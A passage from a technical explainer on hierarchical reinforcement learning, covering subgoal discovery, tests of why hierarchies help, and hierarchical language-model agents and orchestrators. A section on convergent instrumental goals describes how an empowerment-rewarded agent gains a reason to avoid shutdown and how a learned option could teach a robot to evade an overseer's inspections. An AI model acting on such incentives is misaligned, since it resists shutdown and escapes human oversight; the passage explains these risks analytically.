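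When the tasks are journeys between all pairs of states, the best hierarchy often divides the environment at its bottlenecks. It divides the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Four experiments by Solway and colleagues also suggest that people divide new tasks in similar ways.

### Reusable subgoals and convergent instrumental goals

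A convergent instrumental goal is a state that helps an agent achieve many different final goals, as a charged battery does for the delivery robot. Good subgoals are similar, since both betweenness and Solway and colleagues' criterion favour what is useful across many tasks. If the robot's state includes its battery level and many long journeys require a stop at the charger, either criterion could lead it to learn "go and charge" as an option.

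A good subgoal is useful because it makes a solution easier to find, while a convergent instrumental goal is useful because it makes more reward attainable. In the two-room grid, the best route between the rooms already goes through the doorway, so an option for reaching the doorway doesn't raise the best possible return. A full battery does raise that return if the robot would otherwise stop halfway. But if the charger is one step from the start, an option for reaching it saves almost no search.

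A reusable subgoal has to be useful only for the tasks in the chosen set. If most training deliveries go to the canteen, "go to the canteen door" is a good option, though it would be little help to a robot with some other purpose. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is a claim about a much wider range of goals. A formal measure called POWER makes that claim precise by averaging over possible reward functions.

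Empowerment doesn't depend on any goal. A robot that can leave a box in any of 64 places has 6 bits of empowerment even if no task involves the box. Empowerment is therefore closer to a measure of general influence, but its effect on an agent's incentives depends on how an engineer uses it. A robot that is switched off can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent rewarded for staying in high-empowerment states has a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent trained only to learn distinguishable options has no such reason, because its training treats "switched off" as one more state in which an option can end.

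A subgoal can be useful for every training task without giving the agent power over people, as the doorway shows. But if people affect the rewards, a useful subgoal can give the agent power over them. For example, the fork in noughts and crosses scores highly because the opponent can no longer prevent a win.

The same thing can happen with an overseer. Suppose the main corridor takes 100 steps and the back corridor 120, but the overseer stops half the robots in the main corridor for a 100-step inspection, which raises its expected time to 150 steps. Şimşek and Barto measure path length by expected cost, so the shortest paths would run through the back corridor, and their method could make its entrance a subgoal. The robot would then learn an option that avoids inspections, although nothing in the method refers to the overseer.

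A flat agent has the same incentive to avoid inspections, but the option makes avoidance easier to learn and lets the manager reuse it on other deliveries. Engineers should therefore check how each discovered option affects the people around the robot, as well as how much time it saves.

### What discovery costs

Choosing the best options can be harder than solving the task. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of iterations. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, whereas the task itself can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states.

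The proof uses set cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Suppose the robot can start in many places, and value iteration finishes in time only if every starting place is next to a junction with an option that leads to the goal. Finding the fewest junctions that serve all the starting places is then a set cover problem. The result holds even when actions have predictable effects, and when the aim is to do well on average over a distribution of tasks.

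Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a reasonably small set of options in predictable environments, but it takes more computation than solving the task. They recommend it for judging faster methods, not for everyday planning. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a simple rule can still work well in an ordinary building. One such rule uses betweenness, which takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of links to compute. This is manageable for a few thousand states.

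Collecting the data often takes more work than analyzing it. Calculating betweenness requires a map of every state and link, and McGovern and Barto's method requires successful attempts. Şimşek and Barto describe other methods that find subgoals by comparing solutions to many tasks, but the agent must first learn the best policy for each task. They also propose a less demanding version of their own method, which looks for high-betweenness states on small maps built from short stretches of experience.

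Klissarov and colleagues therefore ask over what period the benefits of a hierarchy outweigh the effort of discovering it. Suppose discovery takes a million steps, after which the agent learns each new task in 50,000 steps instead of 200,000. It saves 150,000 steps per task, so its total savings exceed the million steps by the end of the seventh task. If the robot only has to learn one delivery route, the flat agent needs 200,000 steps and the hierarchical one needs 1,050,000.

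## Testing whether a shorter horizon is what helps

A hierarchical agent can learn a route faster than a flat one for several reasons. Information about the reward may spread back along the route in fewer updates. The agent may explore better because it keeps to each behaviour for longer. Or each level may have a simpler policy to learn than one policy for the whole task. An engineer needs to know which of these explains the improvement, because a flat agent can get some of these benefits without a manager or subgoals.

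### Replay and exploration in the four rooms

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that earlier experiments had credited options with the effect of another technique. Most discovery methods found a subgoal and then used experience replay, which reapplies the update rule to stored steps, to learn how to reach it. Researchers compared these methods with basic Q-learning, which uses each step once.

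Jong and colleagues ran three agents in the four-room gridworld to separate the effect of options from the effect of replay. All three used basic Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first then received options for reaching the doorways, with policies learnt by replay. The second received no options but replayed its stored steps, with the same total number of updates. The third continued with basic Q-learning. The first two improved equally, and both did much better than the third.

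Options that are available from the start can even slow learning. An agent with both single moves and perfect doorway options everywhere did worse than one with single moves alone. The agent with options chose at random until it first found the goal, and every option it picked took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. The options helped if the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or if they were never available in the room with the goal, though the second remedy requires knowing which room that is.

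The effect of options disappeared when the agent's initial value estimates were too high. An agent that starts this way keeps trying any action that still looks good, so it has to learn from experience that each alternative is worse. Even an option that led straight to the goal from every cell did not speed up this learning.

Replacing single moves with options leaves an agent less to explore. One agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only single moves inside it. It learnt quickly because it had to choose in fewer than 30 cells instead of 104.

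### Separating training from exploration

Nachum and colleagues asked the same question in their 2019 study, using neural networks and four tasks for a simulated ant. The ant walks round a U-shaped corridor in one task, pushes an obstacle aside to reach its target in another, and pushes a small block to a target in the other two, one of which adds a maze. Hierarchical agents did well after 10 million steps, while flat agents made almost no progress.

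HIRO's ten-step interval has two functions. The manager keeps each subgoal for ten steps while the agent collects experience, and it also learns from ten-step stretches of that experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two intervals separately:

- **Training interval.** On the corridor and obstacle tasks, the agent needed an interval longer than one step to do well. Beyond that, longer intervals brought no consistent gain.
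- **Exploration interval.** Longer intervals tended to help on three tasks and made no difference in the corridor. An agent that chose a new subgoal at every step often still made progress where flat agents had made none.

The length of the interval therefore explains only part of the advantage. To find what explains the rest, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It drew 70 per cent of its training data from its own experience and 30 per cent from HIRO's, so HIRO did much of the exploring for it. The shadow agent also used multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several steps before bootstrapping. With three-step returns, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent with multi-step returns but no access to HIRO's experience made little progress on any task.

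The last experiment replaced the hierarchy's exploration with something simpler. In one version, a flat agent trained on the task took turns with another that walked towards random points. In the other, five flat agents, all trained on the task, took turns at random. Letting each turn last several steps usually worked much better than switching at every step. Each version matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. The first did worse than HIRO at pushing the block through the maze, and the second did worse at moving the obstacle.

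Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped mainly through exploration, and that its benefit in training came from multi-step returns. The evidence for exploration is strong, because the shadow agent succeeded with HIRO's experience and failed without it. The result for multi-step returns is harder to interpret because, as the training target is written, three-step returns also triple the flat agent's discount horizon. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the changed objective rather than faster learning. Varying HIRO's training interval has the same side effect.

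### Value horizon and policy horizon

Park and colleagues removed exploration from the problem by training agents on recorded data. Their datasets hold up to a billion transitions (single steps), about a thousand times the usual size. Scripted controllers produced the recordings by carrying out random tasks, such as moving a random cube to a random place. The trained agent then had to reach goals that the scripts had not targeted.

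A long task can be difficult because of its value horizon or its policy horizon. The value horizon is the number of bootstrapped updates a distant reward must pass through to affect the value of an early state. The policy horizon is how far away the goal is when a single policy must choose an action to reach it. Replacing one-step returns with 50-step returns makes a flat agent's value horizon 50 times shorter, but its policy must still aim for the final goal.

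Shortening the value horizon in this way doesn't change the decision horizon, because the agent still decides at every step. It doesn't change the discount horizon either, because Park and colleagues use per-step discounting.

The combination lock test isolates the value horizon. It consists of a row of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the end. The training data cover both actions in every state equally, so the agent doesn't need to explore, and γ is 1, so rewards are not discounted.

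Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step learning on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information from the end passes through about 4,096 updates to reach the start with one-step learning, and about 64 with 64-step learning. The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Both learners fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's value estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

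### Success rates on four long tasks

In the main comparison, a simulated robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and a simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze. Ordinary flat methods stopped improving well below full success, even with a billion transitions. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, did better on some tasks but did not solve the cube task.

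SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, shortens both horizons. It picks an action as follows:

1. One network proposes 32 subgoals. It has learnt to imitate where the recorded robot was 50 steps later, or 25 in the puzzles.
2. A value function, trained on returns of the same length, scores each subgoal by how well it leads to the final goal.
3. A second network takes the best subgoal and outputs an action. It has learnt to imitate the recorded actions that led to such subgoals.

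A variant, double SHARSA, also proposes 32 actions and picks the best with another value function. In the published algorithm, SHARSA chooses a new subgoal every time it picks an action. Its policies are simpler because each has an easier target, not because the manager acts less often.

The other methods in the table shorten one horizon or neither. Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates recorded actions. SAC+BC learns values and keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. HIQL learns values one step at a time and uses them to train a two-level policy. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over five goals, for a billion transitions (100 million in the maze).

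| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat BC | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| SAC+BC | neither | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step returns | value | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical BC | policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | policy | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

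With multi-step returns alone, a flat agent scored highest in the maze, ahead of every hierarchical agent, and its score on the smaller puzzle rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Multi-step returns did not help with the eight cubes, where only agents with a two-level policy ever succeeded, and one of those had learnt no value function. SHARSA, which combines multi-step returns with a two-level policy, did best on the puzzles.

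The averages combine very different success rates for individual goals. With a billion transitions, SHARSA reached one of the five cube goals 99 per cent of the time, a second 6 per cent of the time, and the other three almost never. It did better with a tenth of the data, averaging 36 per cent. Park and colleagues' results support shortening both horizons, but no single method was best on every task.

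### Why the two studies disagree

In the ant tasks, a flat agent normally had to collect its own experience, so exploration could decide whether it succeeded. Exploration could not contribute in the later study, where agents learned from recorded data. The shadow agent is the closest match to that study because it also received useful experience that it had not collected. It needed multi-step returns to keep up with HIRO on some tasks, which agrees with the humanoid maze result.

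The tasks also differ in length. HIRO's navigation episodes last 500 steps, while the recordings run for 1,000 steps in the cube and puzzle tasks and 4,000 in the maze. In the longer tasks, errors in one-step learning can build up over more updates.

Results still conflict on whether subgoals make a policy easier to learn. Nachum and colleagues found almost no such benefit, but the eight-cube task was impossible without it. The subgoals for their ant were positions on a floor, whereas a robot can rearrange eight cubes in many orders. A simpler policy seems to matter more when a task can be done in many ways. Exploration alone is not always enough in online tasks either. In the internal RL experiments, random codes produced early successes, but an agent that had to choose a new code at every step could not build on them.

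### Shortening the value horizon without a hierarchy

Multi-step returns can be wrong when the recorded behaviour was poor. Suppose the delivery robot is ten steps from the door and γ is 0.99. In the recording, it takes one step forward and then stands still for nine. The true value of stepping forward is 0.99⁹, or 0.91, because a good policy would keep moving and arrive on the tenth step. The ten-step target is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.99⁸, or 0.83, since the robot still has nine steps to go. This target underestimates the value of the first step because it includes the delay from standing still afterwards.

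*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes horizon reduction more broadly. It applies the term to any method that replaces the reward of the full episode with an objective based on fixed-length segments, and it gives hierarchical methods as an example. This definition fits a learner that shortens its training span by ignoring everything after the segment. It fits multi-step returns less well, because the value estimate at the end of the segment still includes later rewards.

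Action chunking avoids the bias in the door example. An action chunk is a list of actions that the agent carries out without reacting to what happens in between. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) estimates the value of a whole chunk instead of the value of its first action. The chunk "one step forward, then stand still for nine" does have a value of 0.83, so the target is correct, and each update still carries the reward back ten steps.

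However, chunks introduce their own bias. Suppose a robot was recorded driving ten steps forward whenever the corridor was clear and stopping whenever someone was in the way. Every recorded example of "ten steps forward" ended well, but a robot that carries out the chunk without looking will sometimes hit someone. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that estimates for chunks are reliable only if replaying the recorded actions blindly would lead to similar results.

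Their method keeps long chunks for learning values but lets the policy choose a shorter chunk, even a single action. A second value function estimates how good the short chunk would be if followed by the best continuation. The agent can therefore react to a person in the corridor while rewards still spread back many steps at a time. The method outperformed earlier ones on the six hardest environments of OGBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents trained on recorded data.

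Li and colleagues describe chunks as reducing the effective horizon, which they count in updates. They discount per step, so the agent gives distant rewards no more weight than it would without chunks.

When an agent collects its own data, comparing action chunks with single actions doesn't show which benefit of chunking matters. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits chunking with both faster propagation of value and more consistent exploration, and an online comparison measures their combined effect.

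### Shortening the policy horizon without a hierarchy

A flat policy trained to reach distant goals may get worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, tested this with an oracle planner, a program that always supplies a good subgoal at a fixed distance. They kept the task and the distance to each subgoal the same, and changed only how far away the goals had been in training. Policies trained by imitation became much less successful as their training goals got farther away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and the size of the decline depended on the algorithm.

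The proposed cause is that a distant goal gives little information about which action to take now. Zhou and colleagues measure this by I(A; G | S), the information that the goal G gives about the recorded action A once the state S is known. Suppose half the recorded robots turn left at a junction and half turn right, and the two corridors later meet. A goal just inside the left corridor shows which way the robot turned, so it gives one bit. A goal beyond the point where the corridors meet gives none if robots from both are equally likely to reach it. A policy trained mostly on these distant goals learns to ignore its goal, and may then fail to turn left even when the goal is just inside the left corridor.

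If the recorded actions depend only on the current state, a goal can never become more informative as it moves further into the future. Mixing unrelated goals into the training data, which also makes goals less informative, worsened the performance of every algorithm tested. The explanation also fits the cube results of Park and colleagues, because three cubes can reach the same final arrangement in up to six orders.

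A worker in a hierarchy avoids the problem because it trains only on nearby subgoals. A flat policy can get much the same benefit. In a method called SAW, a flat policy for distant goals learns to copy the actions of a policy for nearby subgoals, so the agent needs no manager when it runs. Compared with HIQL on 16 OGBench datasets, SAW scored higher on 11, the same on one, and at most 3 percentage points lower on the other four.

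Zhou and colleagues extended SAW by also training the flat policy to respond to small changes in the state as its teacher does. The extended version scored higher than HIQL on all 16 datasets, though by only a point on two of them. With three cubes, it succeeded 30 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for HIQL and 4 per cent for SAW. Differences in network design may explain some of its gains over SAW in the mazes. The comparison shows that a flat policy can replace a hierarchy after training, but the training itself still relied on subgoals.

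### A test protocol

The first step is to give both agents the same discount horizon in steps, calculated as W/(1 − g). Otherwise, a hierarchy with per-decision discounting may perform better because it values later rewards more.

The flat agent should also have the same replay, multi-step returns and tuning effort as the hierarchy. The number of networks matters too. HIRO did worse when Nachum and colleagues merged the manager's and worker's networks into one, and their flat exploration methods worked better with separate networks.

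The engineer can then run these tests:

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Add replay and multi-step returns to the flat agent | It matches the hierarchy | The task needs no hierarchy |
| Train that flat agent partly on the hierarchy's experience | It now matches the hierarchy | The hierarchy helped by exploring |
| Let several flat agents take turns lasting many steps | Together they match the hierarchy | Longer exploration is enough without a manager |
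| Train flat agents on fixed data with one-step and multi-step returns | Multi-step returns do much better | The value horizon was too long |
| Train flat and two-level policies to imitate the same data | The two-level policy does better | The policy horizon was too long |
| Give the flat policy good nearby subgoals | It succeeds | A manager that finds such subgoals could help |
| Give the flat policy good nearby subgoals | It fails | It needs more practice with nearby goals first |

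More than one result can hold at once, as in the puzzles, where agents did best with both horizons shortened. A negative result from the second test should be read cautiously, because a flat agent can struggle to learn from actions it would not have chosen. Nachum and colleagues found their 70:30 mix by tuning, so several mixes are worth trying. For tests on fixed data, the recordings must contain the behaviour the task needs. Park and colleagues checked this by training agents on recordings that the same scripts produced with fewer cubes or buttons.

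If the aim is to reuse options, the tests should also include new tasks. A hierarchy that doesn't help on its first task might still help on later ones, and Nachum and colleagues did not measure transfer.

### Counting the cost of discovery

The budget should count every step of experience, including the steps used to find subgoals and to train the worker. For h-DQN, counting only the joint training of manager and worker would leave out more than half the total. A shadow agent's budget must also include the hierarchy's experience, so a shadow agent is useful for diagnosis but does not reduce the experience needed for training.

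Computation should be counted separately from environment steps because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, an agent can use more computation to learn from fewer steps. If the hierarchy uses recorded data or a hand-built object detector, the flat agent should get the same resource where possible, and the engineer should report what was needed to produce that resource.

Jong and colleagues also point out that their fastest agents saved steps by not exploring most of three rooms, but an agent would normally have to explore those rooms to discover that it could skip them. On a single task, discovering this can therefore take as many steps as skipping the rooms would save.

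How many tasks it takes to make up for the discovery phase depends on which flat agent the hierarchy is compared with. In the earlier example, the hierarchy had made up for a million steps of discovery by the end of the seventh task. If multi-step returns halved the flat agent's requirement to 100,000 steps per task, the hierarchy would save only 50,000 steps per task and would need 20 tasks to make up the same million.

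## Building hierarchies into language-model agents

A language model is a network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when its text is used to take actions, such as controlling a web browser or running code. Engineers who build hierarchies into these agents must first decide what counts as a step. They don't need a fixed list of options, because the manager can write its subgoals in plain language.

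### Tokens, turns and tool calls

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat text generation as reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is one complete response. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer.

An agent works on a longer task over many turns. In each turn, it reads the latest observation, writes a response, and waits for the environment to react. The model writes the whole response as a series of tokens, including any tool call, such as a web search, so a turn is an extended action made of hundreds of smaller ones. The hierarchical agents HiPER, HiMAC and STAC all treat each turn as one step.

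The discount horizon depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. In the household tasks used to test HiPER, responses can have up to 512 tokens and episodes up to 50 turns, so an agent may write 25,600 tokens in an episode. If γ = 0.99 applies once per turn, a reward on the last turn still has a weight of 0.61 at the start. If it applies once per token, the discount horizon is 100 tokens, less than one full-length response.

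Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training sets the discount factor γ to 1. Per-step and per-decision discounting are then identical, and only the training span matters.

### Subgoals written as text

The option-critic needs a fixed number of options before training begins. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, let the model write its own subgoals instead. On every turn, it produces three things:

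1. the word KEEP or SWITCH
2. the current subgoal, which it copies after KEEP and writes afresh after SWITCH
3. one action from a list of those available.

This setup meets most of the definition of an option. The subgoal text identifies the option, the model's choice of actions given that text is the policy, and the choice between KEEP and SWITCH is the termination function. There is no initiation set because the model can write any subgoal in any state. A single network acts as both manager and worker.

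In one household task, the trained agent wrote the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept it while searching three countertops. Once it had the cup, it switched to a new subgoal and went to the fridge.

A language model has already learned a lot about household objects from its training text, so it can propose sensible subgoals without a separate discovery phase. But the hierarchical format alone doesn't make the agent better. When Peng and colleagues prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use it without further training, the success rate on household tasks fell from 8.3 to 2.9 per cent.

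### How HiPER carries credit across subgoals

HiPER learns two value functions. V_high(s) is the expected return if the agent writes a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return if it continues with subgoal o. For a subgoal that lasts k turns and ends in state s′, the manager's target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV_high(s′)

This is per-step discounting, with the turn as the step. The worker's target on most turns is r + γV_low(s′, o), but on the last turn of a subgoal it is

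r + γV_high(s′)

Suppose a subgoal lasts four turns and earns no reward, γ is 0.99, and V_high is 8 where the subgoal ends. The manager's target is 0.99⁴ × 8, or 7.68. If V_high was 7 at the start, the subgoal went 0.68 better than expected, and training makes the model more likely to write it again. The target for the worker's last action is 0.99 × 8, or 7.92. If V_low was 7.5 at that point, the action gets credit for the difference, 0.42. The full calculation also adds later differences, with decreasing weights. For the worker, these come from later turns of the same subgoal, and for the manager, from later subgoals.

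The worker therefore gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position for the next subgoal, unlike HIRO's worker, whose reward depends only on the distance to the current subgoal. In Dietterich's example of a room with two doors, a worker trained like HiPER's would have an incentive to use the door closer to the final goal.

For the choice between KEEP and SWITCH, the training signal is

(q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

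where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability of switching. If a new subgoal is worth 6, the old one is worth 5 and β is 0.25, then switching scores 0.75 and keeping scores −0.25. V_high is an average over the subgoals the model might write, not the value of the best one. Keeping a good subgoal can therefore score above zero, which is impossible when the comparison is with the best available option.

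Peng and colleagues prove that, if both value functions are exact, the worker's training signal varies no more than a flat agent's would. In practice the agent has to learn the value functions, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### What HiPER's scores depend on

The main tests used two text-based benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 turns to buy a product that matches a description. The agent receives a reward of 10 for success and loses 0.1 for a badly formatted response.

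The three main flat baselines were PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. PPO is a standard method that learns a value function. GRPO has no value function and compares the total rewards of several runs of the same task. GiGPO adds comparisons between actions taken in the same state. The table gives success rates in per cent for versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The last row, from a separate study, is for HiMAC, a second hierarchical method.

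| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| HiMAC | 89.9 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

HiPER did especially well on tasks with several dependent parts. With the smaller model, it completed 91 per cent of tasks that involved finding and placing two objects, compared with 76 per cent for GiGPO.

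Part of HiPER's advantage comes from its three-part response format. Adding this format to PPO raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 68.2 to 81.3 per cent, closing about half the gap to HiPER. GiGPO's score rose from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, while GRPO's changed little.

HiPER's score depends heavily on a penalty for each KEEP, which Peng and colleagues added to stop the agent from holding on to one subgoal for a whole episode. HiPER scored 95.3 per cent with a penalty of 0.3 and 76.6 per cent without one, which is below PPO with the same format. Any penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 kept the score above 90 per cent.

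HiPER penalizes the agent for keeping a subgoal, whereas the deliberation cost in earlier work penalizes it for ending an option. HiPER's penalty also changes the objective. An agent that keeps its subgoals for 40 turns loses 12 points before discounting, which is more than the reward for success, so it has a reason to finish quickly or switch subgoals more often.

### HiMAC writes the whole plan first

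In *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a complete list of subgoals before it acts. The worker then follows the list and writes a special marker when it is ready for the next subgoal. If it takes too long on one subgoal, the episode ends with a penalty.

HiMAC has no value functions. It trains the two levels in turn:

1. The planner writes several plans for the same task, and the current worker carries out each one. Training favours plans whose runs earned more than the group's average, and changes only the probabilities of the words in the plan.
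2. The worker makes several attempts at the best of those plans. Training favours the attempts that earned more than average, and changes only the probabilities of the actions.

Both levels learn from the total reward of a run. Training them in turn addresses the moving-target problem, since each level learns while the other's behaviour stays fixed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training both at once lowered the success rate from 92.1 to 85.3 per cent on ALFWorld and from 84.1 to 74.8 per cent on WebShop. Replacing the worker's marker with a fixed number of steps per subgoal lowered the success rate by about 4 points on each benchmark.

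HiPER scored higher than HiMAC on ALFWorld, but HiMAC scored much higher on WebShop with the smaller model. One possible reason is that a shopping request lists the desired features at the start, whereas a household agent has to find the objects before it knows what to do next. But the training budgets also differed. With the larger model, HiMAC needed about 220 iterations to reach 65 per cent on WebShop, while HiPER was trained for 150 in total. Baseline scores differed between the two studies as well. PPO with the smaller model scored 54.4 per cent on ALFWorld in Jin and colleagues' tests and 68.2 per cent in Peng and colleagues'.

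### STAC and unstable subgoals

A model can follow HiPER's format and still make little use of its subgoals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used HiPER to train Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, on 55 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop, the model replaced a subgoal it had held for only one turn. On another 15 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 11 per cent in WebShop, it kept a subgoal that was already at least eight turns old.

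Learned terminations usually fail in these two ways, and here both occurred in the same agent. The KEEP penalty can't explain the frequent switching, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues had turned it off. Peng and colleagues saw switching settle down in their tests, which used larger models and kept the penalty.

STAC is a modification of HiPER that treats both failures as violations of a constraint. It subtracts 0.1 from the training signal for the choice between KEEP and SWITCH in two cases:

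- the agent chooses SWITCH when the subgoal has lasted only one turn
- the agent chooses KEEP when the subgoal has lasted eight turns or more.

HiPER rescales these signals to a standard deviation of 1 before each update, so 0.1 is a small correction. If switching after one turn has a signal of 0.06, STAC lowers it to −0.04, and training makes that switch less likely. STAC leaves everything else unchanged, including the task's reward, the value functions and the signals for subgoals and actions. But the KEEP penalty is part of the reward, so it can affect all of them.

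With STAC, the share of turns with a premature switch fell to 7 per cent in ALFWorld and 15 per cent in WebShop. The agent also held on to old subgoals less often. Its subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 turns in ALFWorld and 2.9 in WebShop.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, at the point where each run did best in validation.

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B |
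|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 44.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| GiGPO | 59.1 | 51.3 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| HiPER | 83.3 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 1.8 |
| STAC | 91.4 | 69.3 | 52.1 | 17.6 |

STAC gains 8.1 and 7.9 points over HiPER with Qwen3, and 23.5 and 15.8 points with Llama. The change in switching is clearer than the gain in success. With only three runs per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.1-point gain is 0.2 to 16.0. One HiPER run also ended with almost no correctly formatted responses, which lowered HiPER's average.

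The comparison doesn't show whether STAC beats a HiPER agent with a well-tuned KEEP penalty, which mattered a lot in the original tests. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Peng and colleagues used, STAC's gain on ALFWorld was smaller, at 3.9 points.

In theory, the engineer sets a limit on each kind of violation, and the penalties adjust until the agent meets it. The experiments used a cruder method, with fixed penalties that depended only on a subgoal's age, so the agent was penalised even when a subgoal needed just one turn. Raising the penalties to 0.4 reduced violations further but lowered the ALFWorld score from 91.4 to 87.5 per cent.

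### Orchestrators and subagents

Many current systems split the manager and worker into separate agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system in which one model, the orchestrator, divides up a task, creates subagents while it works, and combines their results. The subagents can have different tools and work at the same time.

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Its subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations from the environment. Freezing the subagents keeps their behavior from shifting while the orchestrator learns. It also avoids having to decide which subagent deserves credit for a result, which is difficult because a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did its job well.

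The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

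The system measures the length of a task in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents and each takes 30 steps, the task takes 31 critical steps but 301 steps in total. A limit on critical steps therefore gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work evenly, but it doesn't limit the total work that contributes to its reward.

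On tasks that require searching many sources, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent on F1, which combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent. It also finished up to 4.5 times faster.

*E³-Orch* (2026) also trains the orchestrator alone, rewarding it for good results, low cost, and plans that are complete and workable. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) points out that an orchestrator's reward usually arrives only after several rounds of delegation, so the orchestrator has its own credit assignment problem.

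Other systems train the subagent and freeze the main model. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search agent that receives reward only if the frozen main model answers correctly using the documents the agent found.

### Trained and prompted hierarchies

An engineer can also build a hierarchy entirely from instructions and ordinary software. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a main coding agent that starts subagents with their own prompts, tools and limits on how long they can run. One subagent can read code but not change it. The instructions don't give either level a new reward, so any incentives the models have come from earlier training.

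Outsiders often can't easily tell whether a company has trained its agents to coordinate. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe subagents or parallel agents in their public documents for Codex and Claude Code, but neither company discloses there whether it trains these agents to coordinate. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

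The worker's reward can cover very different spans in different trained hierarchies. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) keeps the two levels' rewards separate in a text-based crafting game. The worker learns only from attempts that reach the current subgoal within a step limit, and the manager only from attempts that reach the final goal. The agent succeeded in 56 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent for a prompted hierarchy that used a much larger model.

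| System | Manager's reward | Worker's reward | Span of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | task reward, with penalties for bad format and for KEEP | the same | whole episode |
| STAC | task reward, with a penalty for bad format | the same | whole episode; the two added costs affect only the current choice to keep or switch |
| HiMAC | total reward of a run that follows the plan | total reward of a run that follows the plan | whole episode |
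| SCOPE | reaching the final goal | reaching the current subgoal | whole task for the manager, one subgoal for the worker |
| Kimi K2.5 | task result, with two temporary bonuses | none while the orchestrator trains | whole task |
| E³-Orch | task result, cost and quality of the plan | none while the orchestrator trains | whole task |
| Search agent with a frozen main model | none | whether the main model answers correctly | until the main model answers |
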